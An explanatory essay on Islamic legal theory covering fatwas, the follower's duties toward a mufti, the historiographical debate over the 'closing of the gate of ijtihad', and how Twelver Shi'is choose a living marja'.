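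This raises the question of what good it does to follow an ostensible rule that is wrong. God presumably made the actual rule for a purpose, and a person who does something else does not achieve it. Murtada al-Ansari (d. 1864) suggested that following the prescribed evidence has a benefit of its own, which makes up for what the follower misses. Akhund Khurasani (d. 1911) answered more modestly that the evidence makes the actual rule binding when it leads a person to that rule, and excuses the person when it does not. His answer is simpler and assumes no hidden benefit, but it means that a believer could follow a wrong ruling all her life and gain only an excuse.

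### What the follower receives

On a fallibilist view, a mufti who issues a fatwa on inhalers is reporting a fact, God's ruling, and may be mistaken. An asthmatic who follows the fatwa has done her duty, but her fast may be broken in God's sight without her knowing. On an infallibilist view, there is no further fact for the mufti to get wrong. If he is qualified and has finished his ijtihad, his ruling is correct for her. If an equally qualified colleague reaches the opposite ruling, that ruling is correct for those who follow him.

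This affects how much reason she has to be cautious. If one answer is right, she can improve her chances by satisfying every credible opinion, as al-Sistani's manual allows. She might avoid the inhaler during daylight if she safely can, or use it, complete the fast and make up the day later. If no answer exists apart from what the jurists conclude, those precautions protect her only if a jurist has overlooked a text or got a fact wrong.

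The answer also affects why a layperson should look for the better scholar. A fallibilist can say that this scholar is more likely to find God's ruling. If infallibilism is right, it might seem that any qualified mufti will do, and that she may as well pick the one who gives her the answer she wants. The Shafi'i theologian Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini (d. 1027) is supposed to have said that infallibilism begins in sophistry and ends in heresy, and opponents took "ends in heresy" to mean this kind of picking and choosing.

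Al-Ghazali nevertheless kept his rule that, when muftis disagree, the asthmatic must follow the one she considers more learned. He argued that even if every mujtahid is correct, a jurist may miss a conclusive proof or stop before completing his ijtihad, and a more learned one is less likely to do so. He added that God wants people to live under the discipline of the law and not follow their desires like animals. The first reason is about getting the answer right, and it applies only to mistakes that infallibilists recognise. When both jurists have done their work properly, only the second reason applies, so she follows the better scholar to keep her own wishes from deciding the matter.

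## When must a follower drop or refuse a ruling he was given?

A believer who has chosen the better scholar for good reasons may still have to give up his ruling later. The scholar may change his mind, someone may show her that the ruling contradicts the Qur'an, or she may know something about her case that he never heard. Al-Nawawi's chapter, *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, has rules for most of these situations.

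### When the mufti changes his mind

If a questioner has not yet acted on a fatwa when she learns that the mufti has withdrawn it, she may no longer act on it. The case is harder when a marriage already depends on the fatwa.

Suppose a mufti tells a couple that they may marry without the bride's guardian, a point on which jurists disagree. A year later he reconsiders the hadith "There is no marriage except with a guardian" and concludes that such marriages are invalid. Al-Nawawi held that a man who married on a fatwa, and is still relying on it, must separate from his wife if the mufti retracts it. He compared this to praying in a direction that someone else has worked out. If that person changes his mind during the prayer, the follower must turn too.

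This is consistent with the maxim that one ijtihad does not overturn another, which al-Nawawi applied to acts that were finished before the mufti changed his mind. If the question was open to ijtihad, the questioner does not have to undo those acts. Both of the mufti's opinions are only probable, so the second is no better a basis for judging past acts than the first, and he might change his mind again. If an asthmatic used her inhaler while fasting last Ramadan because a mufti allowed it, she does not have to make up those fasts even if he now thinks that inhalers break the fast, but she can't rely on his old answer this Ramadan.

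The couple's wedding was also over before the mufti changed his mind, but they are still living as husband and wife, and they no longer have a ruling that allows it. The simplest way to reconcile the two rules is for the retraction to end the marriage from now on without invalidating the past year. The couple could presumably marry again with the guardian's consent. They would have been safer with a judge's ruling in their favour, which, unlike a fatwa, is final.

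Al-Nawawi knew of no disagreement about any of this. Ibn al-Salah added a stricter rule for muftis who work within a school. If a Shafi'i mufti discovers that his fatwa contradicted al-Shafi'i's own words, the questioner must undo what she did based on it, even on a question where jurists may differ. Ibn al-Salah said that the founder's text is to such a mufti what the Lawgiver's text is to an independent mujtahid. This puts a fallible jurist's words close to revelation. A milder defence of the rule is that the mufti had authority only to report the school's doctrine, and he reported it wrongly.

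A mufti who changes his mind must tell the questioner before she acts, or afterwards if she has something to undo. Until she hears, her position is the same as before. A mufti who knows the people who consult him can manage this duty, but an office that publishes its fatwas cannot find everyone who has read them.

Twelver followers must likewise act on their mujtahid's new ruling, according to WikiShia's *Changing the Fatwa of a Mujtahid*, but Twelver jurists disagree about whether acts done under the old one remain valid. If al-Sistani changed his ruling and decided that inhaler sprays break the fast, his followers would have to stop using them while fasting. They would also need a ruling on whether the fasts they had already kept while using them were still valid.

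### Rulings that were void from the start

The maxim does not protect a fatwa that contradicts decisive evidence. In that case al-Nawawi required the questioner to undo even a completed act.

*Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity*, by the legal historian Fadel (2023), describes al-Qarafi's test for which rulings a follower must refuse. A later judge can overturn even a court's decision if it violates consensus, a legal principle, an explicit text with only one possible meaning, or an obvious analogy. Al-Qarafi reasoned that a layperson may not follow, even in private, a ruling that would be overturned in court. His example was the Hanafi rule that a neighbour may buy adjoining property ahead of other buyers. The example is awkward because a whole school of qualified jurists accepts the rule. A Hanafi who buys the house next door on his mufti's advice is, by Maliki standards,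 relying on a void ruling, and he has no way of judging which school is right.

A layperson can recognise only the most obvious cases herself. Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars?* (2026), an essay by the historian Ovamir Anjum, gives the example of someone who claims two daily prayers are enough. Every Muslim knows there are five, so a layperson must refuse the claim whoever makes it.

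In less obvious cases, the follower depends on another scholar to warn her. Questioners often carried a sheet of paper from one mufti to the next, so the second could read what the first had written. Al-Nawawi's chapter tells the second mufti to write his own answer without criticising the first answer if the two merely differ. If the first answer is decisively wrong and nobody else will point it out, he must not keep quiet. He should strike it out or replace it, or at least write the correct answer beside it.

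### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose a merchant pours away his stock of vinegar because a mufti has told him that vinegar is forbidden, and a decisive text shows that the mufti was wrong. Abu Ishaq al-Isfara'ini held that the mufti must compensate the merchant if he was qualified to give fatwas, but owes nothing if he was unqualified, because the merchant was at fault for asking him.

This gives the merchant a reason to choose carefully, but it also means that a competent scholar must pay compensation for his mistake while an impostor owes nothing. Ibn al-Salah reported the opinion without comment. Al-Nawawi found it puzzling and suggested two alternatives. Jurists could work out the answer from the rules on people who deceive others over stolen property or marriage, or they could say that the mufti never owes compensation, since a fatwa does not force anyone to act.

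The comparison with deception would help a merchant whom an impostor had fooled along with the rest of the town. The second alternative fits the idea that a fatwa is advice. It is less convincing in a town with only one mufti. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi said that people there must follow his fatwa, so a merchant could fairly reply that he had no choice.

### Asking again

*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* gives two answers on whether a questioner must ask again when she faces the same problem a second time, and it calls each the most correct.

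The judge Abu al-Tayyib thought that a follower must ask again when the same problem recurs, because the mufti may have changed his mind. He made an exception for problems that come up so often that asking each time would be a burden. He said this at the end of a discussion of the direction of prayer, where jurists also disagreed about whether a person must work it out afresh. Al-Nawawi prefers the view that the follower need not ask again, because she knows the first ruling and may assume that the mufti still holds it.

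Ibn al-Sabbagh thought the dispute arose only when the questioner was following a living scholar, since a dead one cannot reconsider. Al-Nawawi disagreed, because a living mufti who follows a dead founder can still change his view of what the founder's school requires.

The value of asking again also depends on how the mufti handles a question he has answered before. Al-Razi let a mujtahid repeat his earlier answer if he remembered the reasoning. According to Fadel, al-Qarafi required him to rethink the question even then, since people learn more as they age and seldom keep all their opinions for life. If al-Qarafi was right, asking the same question again might well bring a different answer. Still, the mufti's duty to announce a retraction makes al-Nawawi's assumption reasonable, at least when the mufti knows how to reach the questioner.

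An asthmatic who uses the same inhaler every day would fall under Abu al-Tayyib's exception. If her doctor switches her to a powder inhaler, that is a new question, and under both views she must ask it.

### "Ask your heart"

Jurists disagreed about whether a questioner must follow a fatwa that she doesn't believe but the mufti stands by. Al-Sam'ani, a Shafi'i jurist, preferred the view that a fatwa binds her only once she feels that it is sound. Ibn al-Salah, who had not found this opinion in anyone else, held that she must follow the mufti whatever she feels if he is the only one available. If there are others, she must still follow the first if he is clearly the more learned and trustworthy. Otherwise she may consult a second, and if he agrees with the first, she must follow the ruling.

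In a well-known hadith, a man named Wabisa asked the Prophet about righteousness and sin. The Prophet tapped him on the chest and told him to ask his heart. Righteousness, he said, is what puts the heart at ease, and sin is what unsettles it, "even if people give you fatwas, again and again". Mutaz Al-Khatib's *Consult Your Heart* discusses this report together with another, which describes sin as something that troubles a person and that he would hate others to see. Both reports appear to make the self a source of moral judgment.

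The hadith has limits. In a longer version that Yaqeen Institute cites, the Prophet goes on to forbid the meat of domestic donkeys and of beasts with canine teeth, so a person who felt at ease eating donkey would still have to stop. The hadith also describes people who permit something that the listener feels is sinful, so it supports holding back from what a mufti allows. It gives much less support for acting on a feeling that something muftis forbid is right.

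A follower can also hold back too much. According to another hadith, a worshipper who is unsure whether he has broken wind should keep praying unless he hears a sound or notices a smell. Anjum uses it to show that doubt alone does not override what a person already knows. He adds that some doubts are a kind of compulsion, which the law aims to cure.

A questioner's unease deserves the most weight when it comes from facts the scholar lacked. The Prophet warned people who brought disputes to him that he might rule for the more eloquent side. He told anyone who was awarded another person's property this way not to take it, because it was "a piece of the Fire". The winner's knowledge that the property was not his outweighed even the Prophet's own judgment. Anjum applies the same reasoning to fatwas, which also rest on assumptions about the facts. An asthmatic who can taste his medicine in his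 throat has good reason to go back to a mufti who assumed that none of it gets there.

The decision is harder when a follower accepts the facts but still thinks the ruling is wrong. Anjum warns of two opposite mistakes. He argues that some Muslims let scholars talk them into silence about Gaza when their consciences rightly objected, while others want to revise Islamic rules on sexuality because their society has shaped their feelings. He therefore asks believers to train their hearts through worship and knowledge before trusting them. This advice is sensible, but it gives a believer no way to judge whether her own heart is trained well enough. Anjum judges his two examples by what he thinks Islam already teaches, so a reader who disagreed about those teachings could judge the examples differently.

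### Fadel on trust

Fadel took the title of his chapter on the muqallid's duties, *Istafti qalbaka*, from Wabisa's hadith. He starts from the puzzle that legal theorists credited laypeople with enough moral and religious knowledge to recognise a true prophet and the basic duties of Islam, but did not let them use it to decide which of two fatwas was better argued. Al-Juwayni said that letting them do so would give free rein to intuition and idiocy.

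Fadel suggests that the problem, at least for al-Shatibi, was self-interest. A layperson judging rulings on her own conduct will tend to prefer the one that suits her. When she judges a scholar's character, she has less at stake, so her moral knowledge is more reliable. Al-Shatibi told followers to look for a scholar whose private conduct matches what he says in public.

Fadel therefore describes the relationship as one of trust, which involves more than depending on someone for information. The follower cannot check the scholar's work when she first consults him, but over time she sees how he behaves and hears how he has treated others, and she can withdraw her trust if he disappoints her. Al-Nawawi similarly forbids people to consult a mufti known for careless answers, or for bending the law to help his friends and hurt his enemies.

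Fadel explains how a layperson who defers can still bear some responsibility. But self-interest can affect which scholar she chooses. If she badly wants to use her inhaler, the mufti who allows it may start to seem wiser and kinder. Fadel concludes that the jurists never properly explained how a layperson's moral knowledge lets her tell a real scholar from a pretender, and he knows of nobody who has done so since.

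### What the questioner has to do herself

The mufti normally has to take the questioner's description of the case on trust. Al-Alwani points out that a jurist may be unable to rule correctly without a precise account from the person concerned. He adds that ordinary people's circumstances determine what counts as harm, hardship or custom.

Muftis knew that some questioners lied. Al-Nawawi advised them to fill any blank space in a written question, because someone might add words after the mufti had signed, as once happened to the judge Abu Hamid al-Marwarrudhi. Some jurists disliked answers that covered every possible version of the facts, since a dishonest reader could see which version to claim.

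She also has to apply the answer. Sedick's *What Is the “Ijtihad of the Layman”?* lists judgments that ordinary Muslims make for themselves, such as which way to face in prayer, whether water is clean and whether they have broken their ablution. Borrowing an answer meant for someone else is risky. Ibn 'Abbas told one man that a murderer cannot repent and told another that he can. He explained that the first man had looked as if he wanted to kill someone, while the second had already killed and was remorseful. A repentant killer who had heard only the first answer would have despaired for no reason.

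Finally, she should ask in good faith. Al-Nawawi writes that a questioner should not tell a mufti to write his answer only if it agrees with another mufti's. Jurists disagreed about whether looking for an easier ruling is bad faith, and al-Shatibi thought it was. He reasoned that a person who knows of only one opinion is following a scholar's honest attempt to find out what God wants, but someone who knows of several and picks the one she likes is following her own desire.

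Al-Qarafi allowed people to look for easier rulings, provided that none was void and that the combination did not violate consensus. A Shafi'i asked him whether he could follow Malik's view that clothes stitched with pig's hair are pure. Al-Qarafi said yes, but warned him to wash for prayer by Malik's rules too. If the man wiped only part of his head, as al-Shafi'i allows, Malik would reject his prayer because of the washing and al-Shafi'i would reject it because of the clothes. Al-Qarafi thought the man might do better to stay with his own school.

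Even this permission does not help someone who misstates the facts. If an asthmatic uses a nebuliser but tells the mufti it is an ordinary inhaler, the ruling she receives does not apply to her own fast.

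## Did Sunni jurists close the gate of ijtihad?

In the thirteenth century, al-Qarafi suggested that a follower might do best to stay with his own school. By then, Sunni jurists belonged to schools too. Western historians long explained this by saying that the jurists had "closed the gate of ijtihad".

Joseph Schacht, one of the most influential of these historians, gave the standard account in a 1964 book that Hallaq quotes. By about 900, Schacht wrote, scholars in all the schools felt that they had settled every essential question. They gradually came to agree that nobody was still qualified to reason independently about the law. Jurists could explain, apply and at most interpret existing doctrine, but they had to accept it without question. Schacht called this unquestioning acceptance taqlid. Other historians dated the closure as late as the thirteenth century, and some used it to explain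 a general decline in Islamic culture.

This account makes three claims: that no later jurist was qualified for ijtihad, that none was allowed to practise it, and that none did. Hallaq rejected all three in 1984, but his evidence is stronger against some than others.

### Did jurists stop practising it?

The easiest of these questions to check is whether later jurists practised ijtihad, and some did. Al-Tabari (d. 922) founded his own school. Al-Istakhri (d. 939), though a Shafi'i, reached some rulings that no school shared. Another Shafi'i, al-Dariki (d. 985), thought for a long time before giving a fatwa and often contradicted both al-Shafi'i and Abu Hanifa. If anyone objected, he recited a hadith with its chain of narrators and said it was better to follow that than either of them.

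In the next century, al-Mawardi required the caliph, his senior officials and every judge to be capable of ijtihad. For caliphs this was more an ideal than a reality, but al-Mawardi was a judge, and his contemporaries considered him a mujtahid. Al-Juwayni wrote a work of legal theory that departed from al-Shafi'i's principles. According to one historian, he claimed to be an independent mujtahid before deciding to follow al-Shafi'i. The Hanbali Ibn 'Aqil (d. 1119) denied that early jurists were superior to later ones, and a biographer recorded more than twenty opinions that he alone held.

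Much of Hallaq's evidence comes from Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1369), a Shafi'i biographer who had reason to present his school's scholars as original, and one of the mujtahids he praised was his father. But he also listed hundreds of these scholars' unusual rulings, mostly from the tenth century or later, which are hard to dismiss as products of his bias.

Hallaq's argument that Sunnis excluded every group opposed to ijtihad is weaker. His main example is the school of Dawud al-Zahiri (d. 883), which Sunni jurists gradually stopped counting as one of their schools. Dawud rejected analogy, but he also condemned taqlid and wanted anyone who could use the sources to do so. His school's exclusion is therefore better evidence that Sunnis valued analogy than that they valued ijtihad in general.

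Jurists did stop founding new schools, so Schacht had noticed a real change. Hallaq accepts that by the late tenth century jurists had tacitly agreed not to found any more, though they rarely explained why. One later explanation was that the early scholars had used up every possible method, leaving none for a new school.

Within the schools, jurists kept reasoning about new problems long after they had become reluctant to call it ijtihad. In the sixteenth century, Ottoman jurists argued over whether a person could endow a charity with cash instead of land or buildings. The practice was already common, but the Hanafi school had long associated it with forbidden interest. Only one early Hanafi, Abu Hanifa's student Zufar, seems to have allowed it, and later Hanafis gave his opinion little weight. The jurist Abu al-Su'ud revived Zufar's opinion and defended it by analogy. His opponents also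 argued by analogy, and nobody on either side was known as a mujtahid. Similar arguments followed over coffee and tobacco.

### Where the phrase came from

Hallaq found no mention of a closed gate in the legal literature of the first five Islamic centuries, which ended shortly after 1100. The Arabic verb used when the phrase later appeared means that the gate "became closed", without implying that anyone closed it. In legal discussions "gate" often just means "way", so the phrase means that there was no longer a way to practise ijtihad, as would happen if all the mujtahids died. Jurists quoted a hadith that God does not take knowledge away suddenly but lets it disappear as scholars die.

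The earliest discussion Hallaq found is a dispute in Baghdad between Ibn 'Aqil and a Hanafi. The Hanafi asked, "Where are the mujtahids?" and added that this "closes the gate of judgeship". He was worried that if judges have to be mujtahids and there are none, nobody can be a judge.

Ibn 'Aqil gave two answers. The first was that Hanafis allowed a less learned man to judge only if a mujtahid approved his rulings, so their own system required a living mujtahid. The second was that without mujtahids there could be no consensus, so the community would have lost one of the sources of its law. These answers show that the Hanafi's claim would be inconvenient, not that it was false. Ibn 'Aqil did not name a mujtahid then living in Baghdad.

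Hallaq concludes that the idea of closure had not occurred to Muslims before this period. He found no earlier use of the phrase, but the fear behind it was older. Al-Juwayni, who died in 1085, had already considered what Muslims should do if all the mujtahids disappeared and only people who could repeat earlier rulings remained. He wrote that this description "almost fits this age and its people". Hallaq emphasises the "almost", but al-Juwayni was clearly worried about a shortage.

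### Can an age be without a mujtahid?

A century after Ibn 'Aqil, al-Amidi devoted a section of his work on legal theory to the question. The Hanbalis and some Shafi'is held that there must be a mujtahid in every age. They cited three hadiths according to which knowledge and sound judgment would remain among Muslims until the Day of Judgment. They also argued that ijtihad is a communal duty, meaning that if nobody performs it, everyone is at fault. An age without mujtahids would therefore leave the whole community in error, which they believed God would not allow.

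Al-Amidi answered with five hadiths predicting that knowledge would decline and scholars would die out. He also argued that ijtihad is not always a duty, because people can rely on earlier rulings that reliable transmitters have passed down. Al-Taftazani (d. 1388) added that a duty lapses when nobody can perform it, so a community without mujtahids would not be at fault.

Al-Taftazani's reply deals with the charge of error, but al-Amidi's is less satisfactory for cases that no earlier jurist discussed. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, dismissed talk of a closed gate because, he wrote, somebody has to perform ijtihad when a new case arises and the texts don't settle it.

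Most Hanafis and Malikis agreed with al-Amidi that mujtahids could die out, but this did not imply that they had. Al-Subki accepted the possibility but thought nobody had proved that it had happened. Others were more pessimistic. Ibn Amir al-Hajj (d. 1474) called ijtihad in his day rarer than the great elixir and red sulphur, substances prized by alchemists.

Al-Rafi'i (d. 1226) went furthest when he wrote that people "seem to agree" that there were no mujtahids in his day, although his own student considered him one. Al-Zarkashi (d. 1392), a fellow Shafi'i, was astonished, because everyone knew that the Hanbalis disagreed. Hallaq notes that supporters of taqlid usually included the word "seem" in this claim, and argues that they would have left it out if they could have cited a real consensus.

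Some of the confusion arose because jurists used the same title for different ranks. Al-Ghazali used "absolute mujtahid" for a scholar who could interpret every branch of the law within an existing school, while Ibn al-Salah reserved it for the founders of the schools. Two jurists could therefore agree about what every living scholar was qualified to do and still disagree about whether any absolute mujtahids were left. A sultan once told Ibn 'Abd al-Salam that if he claimed to be a mujtahid, he should prove it so that he could head a fifth school, and Ibn 'Abd al-Salam replied that there was no place for a fifth school.

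Jurists widely accepted that nobody could match the founders of the schools, but they never agreed that scholars capable of ijtihad within a school had disappeared. When al-Nawawi said that there had long been no independent muftis, he was making the first, widely accepted claim.

### Al-Suyuti and his critics

The Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti (1445–1505) claimed to be a mujtahid and met fierce opposition. He wrote a polemical book arguing that ijtihad is a duty in every age, and said that God had given this duty to him alone in his own age. He thought that by performing it he was saving the rest of the community from sin.

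Al-Suyuti claimed only the highest rank within the Shafi'i school, but he called this rank "absolute", which many scholars understood as the rank of al-Shafi'i himself. He then had to explain that the rank that had disappeared was the founders', which he called "independent". He also hoped to be recognised as the renewer of religion whom, according to a hadith, God sends at the turn of each century, and a renewer had to be a mujtahid.

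Hallaq believes that muqallids had never openly opposed a scholar's claim to ijtihad before al-Suyuti's. According to al-Suyuti, nobody had objected when Taj al-Din al-Subki called himself the mujtahid of the universe and said he did not need to justify the claim. Hallaq blames al-Suyuti's personality for much of the opposition, since he praised himself constantly and called his opponents fools. Most later authors accepted him as the renewer of his century.

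Hallaq treats the renewers as further evidence that every century had a mujtahid. This evidence applies only to people who accepted the custom of naming renewers. Nearly all the renewers were Shafi'is, and the Hanafis and Malikis, who were the most likely to say that mujtahids had died out, put forward no candidates.

After al-Suyuti, far fewer scholars claimed the rank of mujtahid. The Egyptian historian al-Jabarti wrote in the early nineteenth century that his father had given up taqlid and derived rulings for himself, but did not call him a mujtahid. The Yemeni jurist al-Shawkani thought that mujtahids only appeared to have vanished, because anyone who claimed the title faced condemnation and public abuse.

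Al-Shawkani also objected to the idea that jurists had agreed to close the gate. Only mujtahids count towards a consensus, so the people who said the gate was closed could not form one, because they called themselves muqallids. Mujtahids who agreed that there were no mujtahids would be contradicting themselves. There was therefore no binding ban under the jurists' own theory, though it may still have been risky for a scholar to ignore his colleagues' disapproval.

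### Why a legal system might want taqlid

For judges, the restrictions could be official. Vogel's *The Closing of the Door of Ijtihad* approaches the subject through the courts. In classical theory, a judge had to perform a fresh ijtihad for each case, and neither the ruler, other judges' decisions, nor his own past decisions could bind him.

This protects the judge's conscience but makes the law hard to predict. A man buying a house, for example, could not know whether a judge would let the neighbour buy it instead. In the eighth century, the official Ibn al-Muqaffa' complained that courts in one Iraqi town allowed what courts in another forbade, even in matters of life and death. He advised the caliph to choose one ruling on each question and collect the rulings in a written code. The proposal would have given the ruler control of the law, but it was never adopted.

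Vogel suggests that jurists themselves later restricted ijtihad to make their law workable enough to compete with the ruler's. He uses "closing" to mean a limit on ordinary judges and muftis. Leading scholars with the ability, courage and prestige could ignore it. This would explain why people said there were no mujtahids and yet praised some of their contemporaries as mujtahids.

Some scholars wanted a judge to keep to one school, so that nobody could suspect him of choosing his rule to favour one side. Al-Mawardi admitted that this was good policy, but said that the sharia did not require it, and that if a ruler made it a condition of appointment, the condition was void. In later manuals, jurists accepted judges who knew only the rulings of their own school, but still denied that a ruler could require judges to keep to one. The Ottomans eventually did require it, by taking away the jurisdiction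 of any judge who departed from the dominant Hanafi view.

Vogel presents his explanation as a hypothesis. Its weak point is that al-Amidi and his opponents argued about hadiths and communal duties, not about predictable courts. They may have had unwritten practical reasons, but the theoretical works contain no evidence of them. The exchange between Ibn 'Aqil and the Hanafi supports Vogel better, since it began with the question of who could be a judge.

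Fadel (1996), in *The Social Logic of Taqlīd and the Rise of the Mukhataṣar*, also examines how taqlid regulated muftis and judges, and rejects the assumption that ijtihad is the superior way to reason. The *mukhtasar* in his title is a short digest of a school's doctrine. According to the Program in Islamic Law's *Islamic Legal Genres* (2021), which summarises a lecture by Fadel, these digests gave the schools cohesion and made the law more predictable. On this view, a legal profession made up entirely of mujtahids would be a problem for the rule of law, because ijtihad depends on one person's mental effort and others cannot evaluate the result.

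Fadel's point about predictability is persuasive, but the claim that nobody can evaluate an ijtihad seems too strong. Jurists constantly criticised one another's use of hadiths and analogies, but they had no way to make the criticism binding. An agreed digest at least gives a litigant rules to hold a judge to.

Jackson (1996), in *Taqlīd, Legal Scaffolding and the Scope of Legal Injunctions in Post-Formative Theory*, studies how al-Qarafi handled the scope of legal wording. Daniel (2017) explains in *Scholarship in Plain English* that Jackson's "scaffolding" means that jurists reason with the writings of earlier jurists instead of going directly to scripture. Suppose a handbook states that anything entering the body cavity breaks the fast. A mufti can accept that rule and still argue that using an inhaler does not break the fast, either because the lungs are not part of the cavity or because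 the rule was never meant to cover what a person has to breathe.

Jackson and Fadel both think the gate closed in one sense, because jurists came to work from the doctrine of their school. But this did not end legal thought, and the system could still change. It is less clear how sincere these jurists were about following their founders. Islamic Law Blog's *Is Independent Legal Reasoning Incompatible with Following Earlier Jurists* (2024) attributes to Jackson the view that the jurists' claims to practise taqlid were not genuine, and sets out to rethink this charge of disloyalty. The Hanbali school offers some support for Jackson, since Ibn Hanbal left answers to his students' questions but no legal system, and later scholars built one and credited it to him.

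### When following a school counted as ijtihad

Sarıtaş (2025), in *Rethinking the Concepts of Ijtihād and Taqlīd in the Ḥanafī Tradition*, objects that Hallaq and Schacht share a definition of ijtihad. Both look for jurists who ruled directly from the sources or departed from their school, and they disagree only about whether such jurists still existed. Sarıtaş points out that jurists continued to make such rulings after the sixteenth century, when most scholars accepted that no mujtahids were left. It is hard to see why scholars accepted this if such rulings counted as ijtihad.

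He argues that Hanafis from the tenth to the thirteenth century used the word more broadly. To them, a jurist practised ijtihad if he could weigh competing opinions and adopted one because of its evidence, even if it was Abu Hanifa's. A jurist who could do this in every area of the law was an absolute mujtahid, and muqallids were laypeople and students. Al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, said that a person could reach the level of ijtihad by memorising a standard Hanafi law book and the views of the early jurists.

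Sarıtaş also uses a court record about an oath that young men in Central Asia would swear, that any woman they married would be divorced at once. Under Hanafi law the oath took effect, so they could never stay married. Shafi'is considered such an oath invalid, so a Hanafi judge would appoint a Shafi'i deputy to hear the case and tell him to follow his own ijtihad. In the record, the deputy says he exercised ijtihad and found the oath invalid, which was simply the standard Shafi'i view.

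This is good evidence that official language could describe following a school as ijtihad, but weaker evidence of what the deputy did, because everyone involved had a reason to use the word. Two of Abu Hanifa's leading students held that a Hanafi judge could not validly rule by another school's opinion, so the judge had to avoid seeming to dictate the result. The case of al-Dabusi (d. 1039) is harder to explain as a formality. He blamed taqlid on laziness and said the first Muslims had never divided into followers of 'Umar and followers of 'Ali, yet in his own legal writing he defended Hanafi positions like any other Hanafi.

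From the thirteenth century, Hanafis gradually narrowed the meaning of ijtihad. By the sixteenth, Ibn Kamal Pasha could apply the label muqallid to jurists who had counted as absolute mujtahids in their own time. Sarıtaş concludes that the "closing" mainly ended the use of a title, since Hanafi jurists went on working in much the same way.

The change of title may have mattered more than he allows. A Hanafi in 1100 who agreed with Abu Hanifa could say he had weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion. By 1550, a jurist doing the same work was officially repeating someone else's ruling. If he later decided Abu Hanifa was wrong, he first had to explain why a muqallid was entitled to disagree.

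## Why do Twelver Shi'is follow a living jurist and not a dead one?

When Twelver laypeople reach the age at which the law binds them, they must normally choose a living jurist to follow, even if a dead one was more learned than anyone now alive. By contrast, a Hanafi jurist in the sixteenth century could spend his career applying the opinions of men who had died some eight hundred years earlier. Twelvers settled on their rule after they had argued over whether laypeople need mujtahids at all.

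### Akhbaris and Usulis

The Akhbaris take their name from the reports (akhbar) of the Prophet and the Imams. In the seventeenth century, Muhammad Amin al-Astarabadi led their attack on ijtihad. They held that the main Twelver hadith collections were reliable throughout, and that nobody had the authority to derive further rules by other means. The Usulis, named after legal theory (usul), replied that some reports are more reliable than others, and that someone has to sift them and reason from them to cases they do not cover.

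The Akhbaris held that the reports are all sound and contain the whole law, so a layperson consults a scholar mainly to learn what the Imams said. The Usulis held that the reports need sifting and interpretation, so a layperson has to rely on the scholar's judgment. In the late eighteenth century al-Bihbahani led the Usulis to victory in the Iraqi shrine cities of Karbala and Najaf, and only a handful of scholars have remained Akhbari since. Nearly all Twelvers now accept that a person who is not a mujtahid must ordinarily follow one.

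A study on IslamOnline quotes the twentieth-century marja' Muhsin al-Hakim as writing that the Akhbaris and some mujtahids on his own side allowed people to follow dead jurists. This makes sense if a fatwa is close to a report, because a report keeps its value after its transmitter dies, but it is less obvious that a judgment does.

The first marja' whom Twelvers recognised almost everywhere was al-Ansari, who died in 1864, though some biographers trace the office back to the tenth century. Nobody elects a marja'; each believer is supposed to look for the most learned jurist, and if enough of them choose the same man, he becomes very powerful. In *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ*, Takhshid recalls the fatwa of 1891 in which Mirza Shirazi told Iranians to boycott tobacco, after their ruler had given a British citizen a fifty-year monopoly on it. The monopoly collapsed. Such dominance is unusual, though,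 and by 2023 there were more than fifty living maraji'.

### Al-Yazdi's three options

Modern Twelver discussions of taqlid usually start from *al-'Urwa al-wuthqa*, a law book by Muhammad Kazim al-Yazdi (d. 1919). According to *‘Sâhibü’l-‘Urve’ Muhammed Kâzım Tabâtabâî Yezdî ve Taklîd Konusundaki Görüşleri* (2022), the book covers the law in 3,260 numbered issues, and scholars on their way to becoming mujtahids have worked from it ever since. They add notes where they disagree, so an annotated copy shows how later jurists differ on each point.

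Al-Yazdi opened with the three options that al-Sistani's manual still gives: be a mujtahid, follow one, or act with precaution. He applied them to worship and to dealings with others. An Iraqi university's lecture notes on legal theory (2023) explain that they apply even to recommended and permitted acts, because calling an act recommended without any basis is inventing law and attributing it to God.

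Al-Yazdi held that if someone realises she ought to find out the law but ignores all three options, her acts are void even if they happen to be correct. Several annotators objected. Al-Hakim accepted such acts if the mujtahid she later follows considers them valid, and the Office of al-Sistani gives a similar ruling. The milder view seems right if the purpose of taqlid is to assure a believer that she is doing her duty, because her prayer may have been correct even without that assurance.

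Precaution can mean doing something twice. A traveller who does not know whether to shorten the noon prayer prays it once short and once in full. No cautious course exists when one jurist requires what another forbids. *Summary of the Rules of Worship*, also from al-Sistani's office, adds that working out the cautious course often takes extensive knowledge of the law. A layperson who uses precaution instead of following a jurist therefore often needs much of a jurist's training.

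### Choosing a marja'

Besides the necessary learning, al-Sistani requires a marja' to be male, adult, sane, a Twelver, of legitimate birth, living and upright. The *Summary* also rules out anyone unusually prone to mistakes or forgetfulness. Bayynat's *Ways to Knowledge of the Sharī'a*, from the office of the Lebanese jurist Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah (d. 2010), adds long experience of teaching and research. It describes some of the personal conditions as only precautionary, which is understandable, since a man's parentage has no obvious bearing on whether his fatwas are right.

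Al-Sistani requires a believer to follow the most learned jurist, meaning the one best able to understand God's law, if she knows even vaguely that qualified jurists differ on matters she commonly faces. One would expect this rule from scholars who believe that jurists can be wrong.

A believer may identify the jurist to follow in three ways. If she is a scholar, she can rely on her own knowledge. Otherwise she can take the word of two upright experts, as long as two others do not contradict them, and al-Sistani accepts even one expert whom she trusts. She can also become confident by other reasonable means, such as wide acknowledgment among scholars. When the experts disagree, the *Summary* tells her to prefer those with greater expertise, but then she has to judge which experts those are.

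Al-Sistani's office also gives rules for when this fails. If she knows that one of several jurists is the most learned but can't tell which, she must take the cautious course among their fatwas. If two are equally learned, she follows the one who researches his rulings more carefully. If she can't tell which one does, she may usually follow either.

In practice most people ask their local cleric, who listens to his own teachers. This favours a jurist with many students, whether or not he is the most learned. Seminary bodies have also endorsed jurists. After the marja' Araki died in 1994, the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom named seven as qualified, according to ABNA's *Grand Ayatollah Shobeiri Zanjani passes away*. The list helps exclude impostors, but a believer who wants to follow the most learned jurist still has to choose among the seven.

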